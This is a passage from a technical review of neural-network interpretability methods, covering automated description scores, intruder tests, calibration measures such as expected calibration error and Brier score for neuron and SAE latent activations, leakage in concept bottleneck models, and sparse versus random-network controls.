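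The exact gap is uncertain because the stored runs do not include the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. If the marks on non-activating texts were in random positions, the rule's accuracy would be 88.0%, and it would no longer beat the models on significantly more runs. There is little sign that the models used the shortcut, but only 16 items per model could have revealed it. Descriptions did help on natural texts cut at random positions, where one commercial model's simulation score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen recommends reporting every score next to that of the best rule that ignores the description, which seems a sensible minimum. Shuffling the descriptions is an easy second control, and is especially useful because automated scores can be high even for networks with random weights.

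A single score may also be too unstable to choose a neuron's feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 latents in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents. When only the random draw of activating texts changed, this share was about zero in both models for simulation. For detection, it was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest in another, even though average scores hardly changed.

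Rewording the descriptions had little effect on simulation, with values of 0.86 and 0.93, but a large effect on fuzzing, with values of 0.24 and 0.27. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only whether the scores are consistent, not whether they measure interpretability. Anyone testing one neuron's calibration should check its description on several independent draws of text.

### Finding the intruder

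A unit may respond to a pattern that people recognise but can't easily put into words. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) test for this with an "odd one out" task. They take four texts that activate a latent, all from the same tenth of its activation range, and add an intruder that activates other latents but not this one. Each text is 32 tokens long. They highlight the active tokens in the four texts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The evaluator has to find the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

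People found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 latents from a small language model, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. The human scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. This supports using a language model as the evaluator, although the human scores came from Paulo and Belrose themselves.

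Paulo and Belrose also used texts that all activated the same latent, with the intruder taken from a different part of the activation range. If a latent stood for one feature that is either present or absent, its weaker and stronger activations should look alike, and the evaluator should do no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B identified a weakly activating text among strongly activating ones 51% of the time, but a strongly activating text among weakly activating ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose rule out the idea that most of these latents represent a single on-off feature. But weak activations could also differ from strong ones because they occur on ambiguous inputs, as they should if activation represents certainty, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

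The intruder test would give confusing results for the dog-or-car neuron. About half the time, four randomly chosen activating photographs would include three of one kind and one of the other. An evaluator who saw three dogs, a car and a bird might well choose the car as the intruder. The test could also miss an overly broad interpretation, since random intruders for the "Hello Tom" latent will seldom contain "Tom". The test is useful for finding units worth studying, but it doesn't produce the labels needed to test calibration.

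### When a neuron fits two concepts

The scores of fit cannot show whether "dog or car" is one concept or two, because they depend only on the activations and labels. If we replace the 20 car photographs with 20 cat photographs and leave the activations unchanged, the feature becomes "dog or cat" and all the scores stay the same. Yet most people would accept "dog or cat" as a single concept, because they have the word "pet" for it. Oikarinen and colleagues use a "pets" neuron of this kind as an example, and they note that researchers often model a polysemantic neuron as an "or" of several concepts.

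We also can't decide whether a feature is a single concept by checking whether one word names it, because a car that brakes for obstacles could use one concept that covers both dogs and other cars. But if we allow any list joined by "or", every neuron that outputs only 0 and 1 has a perfect feature. Neuron B would perfectly detect "photograph 3, or photograph 8, or photograph 15" and so on through all 20 of its active inputs. Testing the feature on new inputs would expose such a list, but "dog or car" could remain perfect on every new photograph.

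The definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition* also disagree about whether "dog or car" is one. It is a feature if any function of the input counts, or if any property that people can understand counts. It might well not be if a feature must have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network, since such a network could give dogs and cars separate neurons. Whether to call it one concept has to be decided on grounds other than the scores.

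One response is to give a unit more than one description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) does this starting with 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations. A sentence-embedding model turns each text into a vector that reflects its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. A language model then describes each group from its 20 most strongly activating texts. The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the five descriptions. Low similarity suggests that the unit responds to several concepts. PRISM linked one neuron in GPT-2 XL to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, although earlier researchers had called it possibly monosemantic.

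To check the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts for each description and compared the unit's activations on them with those on 1,000 random texts. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the average AUROC was 0.65 over all five descriptions and 0.85 for the best of the five. An earlier method that gives each neuron one description scored 0.64.

The 0.85 overstates how good the descriptions are, because the best of five will score fairly well even by chance. In a control in the preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, descriptions taken from other neurons reached 0.65 for the best of five and 0.52 on average. The neuron's own descriptions scored clearly higher on both measures. But AUROC is also one of the metrics that often failed to drop when half of the labels were missing, so it favours narrow descriptions like those that clustering tends to produce. The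 results were weaker for SAE latents. On Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, the best PRISM description averaged 0.54, below the 0.62 for the single descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for such units.

For the dog-or-car neuron, PRISM would probably describe some groups as dogs and others as cars. The polysemanticity score would depend on how similar these descriptions are under the embedding model, so it isn't a neutral measure of whether the neuron has one concept. But the descriptions would give a researcher the features "dog", "car" and "dog or car" to test separately, and the neuron's activation would match the observed frequency only for "dog or car".

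## Testing whether an activation's value is a probability

Once a neuron has a candidate feature and every input has a label, a researcher can compare the neuron's values with how often the feature occurs. Meteorologists check rain forecasts in the same way, by collecting all the days with a forecast of 90% and counting how many were rainy. For a neuron the steps are:

1. Sort the inputs into groups with the same or similar activations.
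2. In each group, calculate the average activation and the share of inputs that contain the feature.
3. Plot the share against the average activation. The result is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated neuron's points lie on its diagonal.

Neuron A's two points, (0.9, 0.9) and (0.025, 0.025), lie on the diagonal, and so does C's single point at (0.2, 0.2). B's points, (0, 0.2) and (1, 0.2), form a flat line, because the feature is equally common whatever B outputs. D's points, (0.4, 0.025) and (0.6, 0.9), form a line much steeper than the diagonal. A line flatter than the diagonal indicates overconfidence, and a steeper line indicates underconfidence.

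The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of the groups. If group *g* has $n_g$ of the *N* inputs, an average activation of $\bar a_g$ and an observed frequency of $f_g$, then

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_g\frac{n_g}{N}\,|f_g-\bar a_g|$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the activation and the label $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

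$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i(a_i-y_i)^2$$

With *p* for the base rate, the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_g\frac{n_g}{N}(f_g-\bar a_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_g\frac{n_g}{N}(f_g-p)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration error, so lower values are better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the feature's frequency in each group is from the base rate, and higher values are better. Uncertainty depends only on how common the feature is. The split into these three terms is exact if all inputs in a group have the same activation, and approximate otherwise.

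The last measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), called AUROC in the previous section. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of inputs with the feature that lie above the threshold against the same share for inputs without the feature. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Measure | Better when | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | lower | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.36 |
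| Brier score | lower | 0.0375 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.168 |
| Reliability | lower | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.1305 |
| Resolution | higher | 0.1225 | 0 | 0 | 0.1225 |
| Uncertainty | (fixed) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| AUC | higher | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |

The constant neuron C has a better Brier score than D, although C carries no information about the input and D carries as much as A. D's resolution lowers its score by 0.1225, but its miscalibration raises it by 0.1305. A researcher who has to use the values as they are would therefore do slightly better with C, while one with a few hundred labels can correct D and would have no use for C.

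No single row is enough, because the calibration error can't distinguish A from C, and AUC, which depends only on the order of the activations, can't distinguish A from D. The Brier score combines calibration and ranking but is hard to interpret without its parts. The skill score, 1 − Brier/(*p*(1 − *p*)), is a useful summary that compares the neuron with one that always outputs the base rate. It is 0.77 for A, −1 for B, 0 for C and −0.05 for D.

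### Choosing the groups

Inputs are easy to group when a neuron has only two activation levels, but most real neurons output a different number on almost every input, so the calibration error depends on how the researcher draws the groups. If the groups are too wide, overestimates and underestimates cancel. For example, putting all 100 inputs into one group lowers B's calibration error from 0.32 to 0, because B's average activation and the feature's frequency are both 0.2.

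Groups that are too small cause the opposite error. If we drew samples of 20 inputs at 0.9 and 80 inputs at 0.025 from a population in which A is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequencies would differ from these values by chance, and the calibration error would average about 0.02. The formula uses absolute differences, so these differences don't cancel, and they grow as the inputs are split into more groups. It therefore helps to report the error expected from a calibrated neuron with the same activations on a sample of that size.

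Rare features are hard to test with a simple random sample. If a feature is present in one token in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 labelled tokens will contain about one example. It is better to label a random sample from each activation group, say 100 tokens from each, and then weight the groups by their share of all tokens. For a ReLU neuron or a latent, inputs with an activation of exactly zero should have their own group. That group needs the most labels, because missed examples are spread thinly across a very large number of inputs.

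### A check without groups

For a calibrated neuron, the Brier score can be calculated without any labels. Take all the inputs on which the neuron outputs *a*. If the neuron is calibrated, a share *a* of them contain the feature, and each of these contributes a squared error of (1 − *a*)². The remaining share, 1 − *a*, contributes *a*². The average is

$$a(1-a)^2+(1-a)a^2=a(1-a)\big[(1-a)+a\big]=a(1-a)$$

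This holds at every activation level, so the Brier score of the whole neuron equals the mean of *a*(1 − *a*). A quick test is to compute the Brier score using the labels and compare it with the mean of *a*(1 − *a*), which requires only the activations.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0375 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.168 |
| Mean of a(1−a) | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.072 |

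If the feature is present in a share *r* of the inputs with activation *a*, the same algebra gives a gap of (*r* − *a*)(1 − 2*a*) for those inputs. The gap is positive if the values are too extreme, as B's are, and negative if they are too close to 0.5, as D's are.

A gap of zero doesn't prove calibration. A neuron that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and a mean *a*(1 − *a*) of 0.25 whatever the base rate, and errors at different levels can cancel. The test therefore works in one direction only, and in that direction we have to allow for chance. If a neuron is calibrated, the gap's standard deviation over repeated labellings is

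$$\frac1N\sqrt{\sum_i(1-2a_i)^2\,a_i(1-a_i)}$$

For 100 inputs with D's activations, the gap's standard deviation is about 0.01, so D's gap is more than seven standard deviations from zero. With A's activations, the standard deviation is 0.017, so a gap of 0.03 would be unremarkable. The ratio of the gap to its standard deviation is Spiegelhalter's *z*.

An even simpler check is whether the average activation equals the base rate, as it must for a calibrated neuron. D fails with an average of 0.44. B passes with an average of exactly 0.2, so this check is best used to rule neurons out.

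### Recalibration

Because a ReLU neuron's scale is arbitrary, a researcher has to learn the conversion to probabilities from labelled inputs. One method is the sigmoid fit already used for rescaling, known as Platt scaling:

$$P(f\mid a)=\sigma(\alpha a+\beta)$$

For D, the best fit is α = 29.3 and β = −15.4, which turns D into A. For B, the best fit is α = 0 and β = −1.39, which turns B into C.

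Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the activation rises. It sorts the inputs by activation and fits the step function that best matches the labels without ever decreasing. Suppose three equally large groups, in order of activation, contain the feature 10%, 40% and 30% of the time. The last two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns 35% to both. Isotonic regression can fit curves that a sigmoid can't, but it needs more labels. On a small sample it will fit a rising step function even to random activations, so the researcher has to test the result on held-out inputs.

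Temperature scaling, a popular method for classifier outputs, divides the log odds by a single number. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use it to improve the probabilities from which they estimate entropies. Temperature scaling would not correct D's values, because the log odds of 0.6 and 0.4 are equal and opposite. Dividing them by any number gives two probabilities that add up to 1, but the right values, 0.9 and 0.025, add up to 0.925.

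All these methods also fail for some neurons. If a feature is most common at medium activations, no increasing function can turn the activation into the feature's probability.

A successful recalibration supports a weaker claim than the one we started with. Even B becomes calibrated once every value is replaced by 0.2, so we learn little about the neuron from good calibration after fitting. Fitting can't create resolution, however. After an ideal recalibration, the Brier score is the uncertainty minus the resolution. This score is 0.0375 for D and 0.16 for B. We can then say that D carries a probability on another scale, because someone who knows the conversion, which came from the labels, can recover the probability from the activation.

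### When the base rate changes

A conversion fitted on one population of inputs can fail on another. Suppose neuron A still outputs 0.9 on 90% of photographs with a dog and 2.5% of those without, but only 2% of photographs now show a dog. Among 10,000 photographs, 200 have a dog, and A outputs 0.9 on 180 of them. It also outputs 0.9 on 245 of the 9,800 without a dog. The true probability of a dog when A outputs 0.9 is therefore 180/425, or about 0.42.

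| Base rate | True probability at 0.9 | True probability at 0.025 | A's Brier score | Brier score of the base rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.093 | 0.062 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.16 |
| 2% | 0.42 | 0.0021 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 0.13% | 0.045 | 0.00013 | 0.021 | 0.0013 |

A's Brier score improves as the feature gets rarer, even though its values become less accurate. At a base rate of 2%, A already scores worse than a constant output of 0.02. Brier scores are therefore not comparable between features with different base rates, although skill scores are more comparable. The AUC stays at 0.94 in every row because it depends only on the rates within each group.

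If only the base rate has changed, the researcher can easily correct the activation using just an estimate of the new rate. The researcher converts the activation to log odds, adds the new prior log odds and subtracts the old ones. For A's activation of 0.9, this gives 2.20 − 3.89 + 1.39 = −0.31, and σ(−0.31) is 0.42. The correction fails if the rates within each group have changed too, for example because the dogs in the new photographs are farther away, and the researcher then has to label some of the new inputs.

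The top row of the table matters for published results because many tests use equal numbers of inputs with and without the feature. A probability measured on such a set can be far too high for ordinary text or photographs.

### A latent for Arabic script

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) is one of the earliest detailed studies of how often a feature is present at different activation levels. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They most closely examined one set of 4,096 latents, which includes a latent that responds to Arabic script. Because each script has its own range of character codes, they could label Arabic tokens automatically.

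Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. This share rose with activation, from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. The rise is consistent with the activation measuring certainty on a scale other than probability.

These percentages depend on how common Arabic is in the training data as well as on the latent. The odds that a token was Arabic rose from 0.0013 before seeing the latent to 0.33, or a probability of 25%, after seeing a faint activation. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 256, so even a faint activation was strong evidence of Arabic. If 10% of tokens were Arabic and the likelihoods stayed the same, the same faint activation would mean a probability of about 97%.

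The rising frequency also doesn't show that the network was uncertain. A token's script is usually clear from the token itself, so an ideal detector would have little need for intermediate values. A weak activation on English text is more likely to come from interference than from uncertainty about the alphabet. Bricken and colleagues suggest something similar for latents in general, since a latent whose direction is slightly off could behave inconsistently at low activations. Calibration concerns what an observer can infer from the activation, and noise can leave an observer rightly unsure even when the network's evidence was unambiguous.

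Zero activations were harder to interpret. A zero didn't mean that the token wasn't Arabic, because the latent didn't fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", where another latent fired instead. Such misses would barely show up in a calibration plot, because even if the latent had missed every Arabic token, only 0.13% of its zeros would have been wrong.

Label errors can also make a latent look poorly calibrated. For a latent that responds to DNA sequences, an automatic rule labelled text as DNA only if it was a string of A, T, C and G. In random examples from several activation levels, the latent and the labels sometimes disagreed, but the latent was right in all except two of these cases, for instance because a space in the sequence had made the rule fail. Plotting the latent against those labels would have made its weaker activations look less reliable than they were.

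To test whether the pattern was general, one of the researchers scored 412 activation ranges from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. High ranges fitted the proposed interpretation better than low ones. This is decent evidence that strong activations are easier to interpret, but it comes from a very small model and one judge, and finding that higher ranges fit better doesn't show that activation values are probabilities.

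### Computing the posterior from the activation

A more direct approach is to estimate the distribution of a unit's activations for each concept and apply Bayes' rule. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, did this for Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, both for coordinates of the hidden state and for SAE latents. They used five labelled datasets, such as news articles about world affairs, sports, business and science. For a unit with activation *x*, the probability of concept $c_i$ out of *k* concepts is

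$$\pi_i(x)=\frac{P(x\mid c_i)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k}P(x\mid c_m)}$$

The formula has no base rates because Fereidouni and colleagues assume that all concepts are equally likely. With two equally likely classes, "dog" and "no dog", the formula would give 0.97 for neuron A's upper value, as in the first row of the base-rate table. The result also depends on the dataset. A probability of 0.9 for sports is the probability that a passage is about sports rather than one of the three other kinds of news. It could be much lower for text in general, where most passages belong to none of the four.

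The activations for each concept roughly followed a bell curve. For some units the curves for different concepts were well apart, while for others they coincided. With such curves, a higher activation need not mean a higher probability. If the curve for sports is narrower than the others, the posterior probability of sports peaks at an intermediate activation and falls on both sides, so the strongest activations indicate a different subject.

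To summarise the overlap, they calculated a separability score from 0 (identical distributions for all concepts) to 1 (no overlap).

| Dataset | Hidden-state coordinates | SAE with 16,000 latents | SAE with 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
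| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The latents separated the concepts better on every dataset. But a unit automatically gets a score of 1 if all its activations belong to one concept, which is true of any latent that fires only once. Since large SAEs have many rarely active latents, this rule may explain part of the latents' advantage. The score also measures discrimination, not calibration. On our 100 inputs, A and D would both get 0.82, and B and C would get 0.

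The posteriors were useful for removing a concept from the model. Fereidouni and colleagues multiplied each activation by 1 − π instead of setting the unit to zero. This nearly eliminated activations typical of the target concept and changed others little. On news topics with the larger SAE in the table, both methods lowered accuracy on the target topic by 0.60 more than on the others. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by 0.23 with their method and by 4.76 when the units were set to zero. Their method raised perplexity the least in all 25 experiments on Gemma.

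This is good evidence that an activation's exact value contains information that an on-off reading discards, but not that the activation is itself a probability, because the researchers had to estimate a separate conversion from activation to probability for each unit and concept. They judged the resulting posteriors by how well these guided the suppression, which doesn't test whether the concept is present in 90% of cases with a posterior of 0.9.

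### Intensity or confidence

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that researchers first hoped a latent's magnitude would correspond to "something like intensity or confidence". Intensity and confidence are different quantities. Suppose a neuron that responds to dogs outputs 0.5 on each of 40 photographs. If 0.5 is a degree of confidence that a dog is present, about 20 of the photographs contain one. If it is an intensity, such as the share of the picture that the dog fills, all 40 do.

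A reliability diagram can distinguish these cases when the feature is clearly present or absent. One unit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) has three distinct values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. If we scaled these to 0, 0.5 and 1, the feature "inside a list" would be present every time the unit output 0.5, and the feature "inside a nested list" would never be. The middle value represents an exact depth rather than uncertainty. The activations of other units in the paper grow steadily through a text, which helps the model attend to recent tokens.

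The diagram is less helpful if the feature itself is a matter of degree. If perhaps half of people would call 25 °C hot, a unit that simply tracked temperature could output 0.5 at 25 °C and match the labels perfectly, without representing any doubt about the temperature. A researcher can check for this by varying the degree of the feature and the clarity of the evidence separately. With dogs, that could mean changing only the dog's size in sharp photographs, then keeping the size fixed and blurring the picture. Confidence should stay close to 1 for a small dog in a sharp photograph and drop as the blur increases. A measure of size should fall for the small dog however sharp the photograph is.

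A unit may also combine both. If the evidence leaves an even chance of 10 °C and 30 °C, the expected temperature is 20 °C, the same as if the model were certain of 20 °C. So even a perfectly accurate estimate of a graded property may not show how confident the model is.

Goodfire's own objection is that many properties seem to lie along curves in activation space, while a latent is a straight direction that covers only part of a curve. For temperature, one latent fires at the cold end of the curve and another at the hot end. Goodfire therefore recommends interpreting latents in groups. On this view, a latent's magnitude depends partly on how close the input is to the part of the curve that the latent covers, so a weak activation could mean a different temperature rather than less certainty about the temperature. The examples support this for some properties, but they don't rule out reading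 activations as confidence for features that are either present or absent.

Some researchers avoid the problem by discarding the magnitude. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE latents to find differences between groups of survey answers, and counts a concept as present if its latent is active on any token. The September 2026 draft explains that magnitude is not yet well understood. This choice is cautious, but applied to the Arabic latent, it would treat an activation with a 25% chance of being right the same as one with a 98% chance.

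In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders whose latents can only be 0 or 1. They noted that many ordinary latents are interpretable only when strongly active, and argued that continuous values let uninterpretable information through. The binary latents were easier to interpret, but they reconstructed the original activations less accurately, and more of them were active extremely often without any clear meaning. After an adjustment for how often latents fire, the continuous latents scored slightly better on interpretability. These results don't favour discarding the magnitude, but they don't show that it represents confidence either.

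Deciding between intensity and confidence for a particular latent requires labels for the ambiguity of each text as well as for the feature.

### Units trained to be probabilities

Unlike the neurons and latents discussed so far, the concept units in a concept bottleneck model have a training objective that should make their values probabilities. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predicts the species from those values alone. People supply labels for both the concepts and the species. In the simplest version, each concept has one sigmoid unit, whose value should approximate the probability that the concept is present.

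The two stages often learn together, by minimising

$$\lambda L_{\text{concepts}}+L_{\text{task}}$$

where each *L* is a measure of prediction error and λ sets the weight of the concepts. The usual concept error is lowest when the unit outputs the true probability. The task error, however, falls whenever the concept values contain anything that helps to predict the species. As a result the values may carry information that has nothing to do with their concepts, which researchers call leakage.

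The calibration scores would detect little of this. For example, suppose half of the photographs were taken in snow, and snow is unrelated to dogs. Let neuron A output 0.91 and 0.03 for the photographs taken in snow, and 0.89 and 0.02 for the others.

| | Original A | A with information about snow |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.006 |
| Brier score | 0.0375 | 0.03754 |
| AUC for dogs | 0.94 | 0.94 |
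| Accuracy when guessing snow from the value | 50% | 100% |

Anyone reading the value would be almost exactly right about dogs, but the next layer could also determine the weather from it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team because this helps the model predict that a person is male.

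There are several ways to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the amount by which the model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. In the snow example this is 50 percentage points. Makonnen and colleagues measure how much the predicted concepts reduce uncertainty about the task label once the true concepts are known:

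$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here *c* is the true concept, $\hat c$ is the predicted value, *y* is the task label and *H* is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty in bits. If the task is to recognise snow, the true dog label leaves one bit of uncertainty and A's value removes it, so the leakage is one bit. In practice they estimate the two entropies by training two classifiers, one with the predicted concepts and one without them. On artificial data the estimate mostly fell as they reduced the leakage, but a few estimates were negative, which the true leakage cannot be.

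*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses two scores. The first compares how much information a predicted concept gives about the task with how much the concept's true value gives. The second compares how much information two predicted concepts give about each other with how much the two true concepts give about each other. The paper's simplest example has two concepts and a task whose answer is yes if either is present. With a low λ of 0.01, the values for the first concept were distributed more like the answer to the task than like the concept.

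They also compared two models that both had a concept accuracy and AUC of 1.000 on a set of images of three-dimensional shapes. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the final stage of one model did as well as a stage trained on the true concepts, but the final stage of the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. The second model had learned to rely on something in the values besides the concepts. This is strong evidence that even perfect concept accuracy and AUC can't rule out leakage.

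Raising λ reduced leakage but didn't remove it, and when λ was above about 10, the models often failed to learn the task. Leakage was harder to reduce when the units output unbounded log odds instead of probabilities. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that ProbCBM, a design intended to represent uncertainty about concepts, leaked the most on both of Parisini and colleagues' scores. An ordinary concept bottleneck model leaked about half as much on the task score (0.052 compared with 0.108). Each figure comes from a single training run, so the ranking is tentative.

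Researchers disagree about whether binary values prevent leakage. Parisini and colleagues treat models with binary concepts as free of leakage by definition, provided the concept stage learns separately from the task. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage through binary concepts, though less of it. A binary value has less room for extra information, but the pattern of its errors can still reveal some.

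Makonnen and colleagues conclude that leakage prevents us from interpreting a predicted value as the probability that the concept is present. This seems too strong, because in the snow example the value is still an excellent estimate of that probability. Leakage can occur even with perfect calibration. If all the blurred photographs come from one camera, a calibrated 0.5 for "dog" on those photographs also identifies the camera. Leakage does undermine the further assumption that the value is only a probability and that later layers use it as one.

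This distinction affects people who rely on the model. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode that information in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrected the value would then unknowingly erase the information about spread.

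*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign because lists of concepts are rarely complete. If a model has to recognise reptiles and nobody has labelled scales, strict concept values would make it less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model so that it still performs well when people replace all its concept values with true ones. He accepts that leakage can do harm in other cases. One objection is that leakage stops users from reconstructing the model's reasoning from the concepts. He replies that an incomplete list prevents this anyway.

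The argument is persuasive as advice on building accurate models, but one of its premises is a problem for reading activations as probabilities. Even units trained on labelled examples to output probabilities tend to carry other information when it helps with the task. Ordinary MLP neurons are trained only on the task, so good calibration against one feature gives little reason to think that they carry nothing else. A researcher can look for the extra information by taking only inputs with the same label, such as the 20 dog photographs, and testing whether the activation predicts anything else about them.

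## Checking whether better scores mean more interpretable neurons

Sparsity and vertex alignment can be measured without labels, so they would be a useful shortcut if neurons with better scores were also easier to interpret. The best recent evidence that sparser neurons are easier to interpret comes from Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, who built a small language model in which very few neurons can be active at once.

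### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

The Sparse Transformer has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP block computes

$$\text{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big)$$

where TopK keeps the *K* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. In the main model, each block has 8,192 neurons and *K* is 8, so the average neuron is active on about 0.1% of tokens. To prevent dead neurons, the researchers reset any neuron that had almost stopped firing, which left 3.5% of neurons dead at the end.

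They compared this model with dense models, which have no TopK step. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons from each model based on the neuron's strongest activations, then used the description to judge 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Automated interpretability score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 0.500 | |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
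| Dense, predicts text as well as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The sparse model beats the guessing level of 0.5 by more than twice as much as the dense model of the same width does. Extra width also seems to help a little, but it can't explain most of the difference.

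Small circuits give some support that doesn't depend on descriptions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98, and it kept 95% of that probability with all but 11 MLP neurons set to zero. For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12.

They also trained a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse blocks. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". So two blocks can compute nearly the same function even when the neurons in one are much more mixed than those in the other.

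The comparison of scores doesn't control for how often the neurons fire. Suppose a dense neuron is active on 30% of tokens, and its strongest activations are all on words for loud noises. GPT-4o-mini would describe it as a neuron for loud noises, but many of the other tokens that activate it would have nothing to do with noise, so the description would score badly. In the Sparse Transformer, TopK removes most weak activations before scoring. A fairer test would count each dense neuron as active only on the 0.1% of tokens that activate it most strongly. If the gap then closed, the sparse neurons would be no more specialised than the dense ones at their strongest activations. They would still have the advantage that the Sparse Transformer makes its predictions without the weak activations, which a dense model uses.

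The comparison doesn't include an untrained model either. In a first layer with random weights, and ignoring attention, each token would always switch on the same eight neurons. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the average neuron would respond to a fixed list of about ten words, which a language model might describe quite well. The evidence also comes from one sparse model, one random seed and very simple stories. These results are good evidence that forced sparsity raises the score, but weaker evidence about why it does.

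### Random networks with good scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the missing control on SAE latents. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained separate SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
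- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never has the same vector twice

They drew 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. The main score was the AUROC in the fuzzing test.

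In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. The randomised versions did relatively worse in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction results were similar, with the randomised versions generally closer to the trained model than to the noise version. Changing the SAEs' size or giving them ten times as much data made little difference in the models where the researchers tried it.

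The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, which an SAE can pick out. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". To measure how specific the latents were, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, which is low if a latent responds to only one word. The entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised models. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still scored well.

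A latent for "papers" does correspond to a real feature, and its activation could be well calibrated. The high scores may therefore be correct, but they are poor evidence that a latent represents anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues advise researchers to treat the usual metrics as useful but insufficient, routinely include randomised models, and measure how abstract the features are. They don't claim that SAEs fail to find what trained models have learned.

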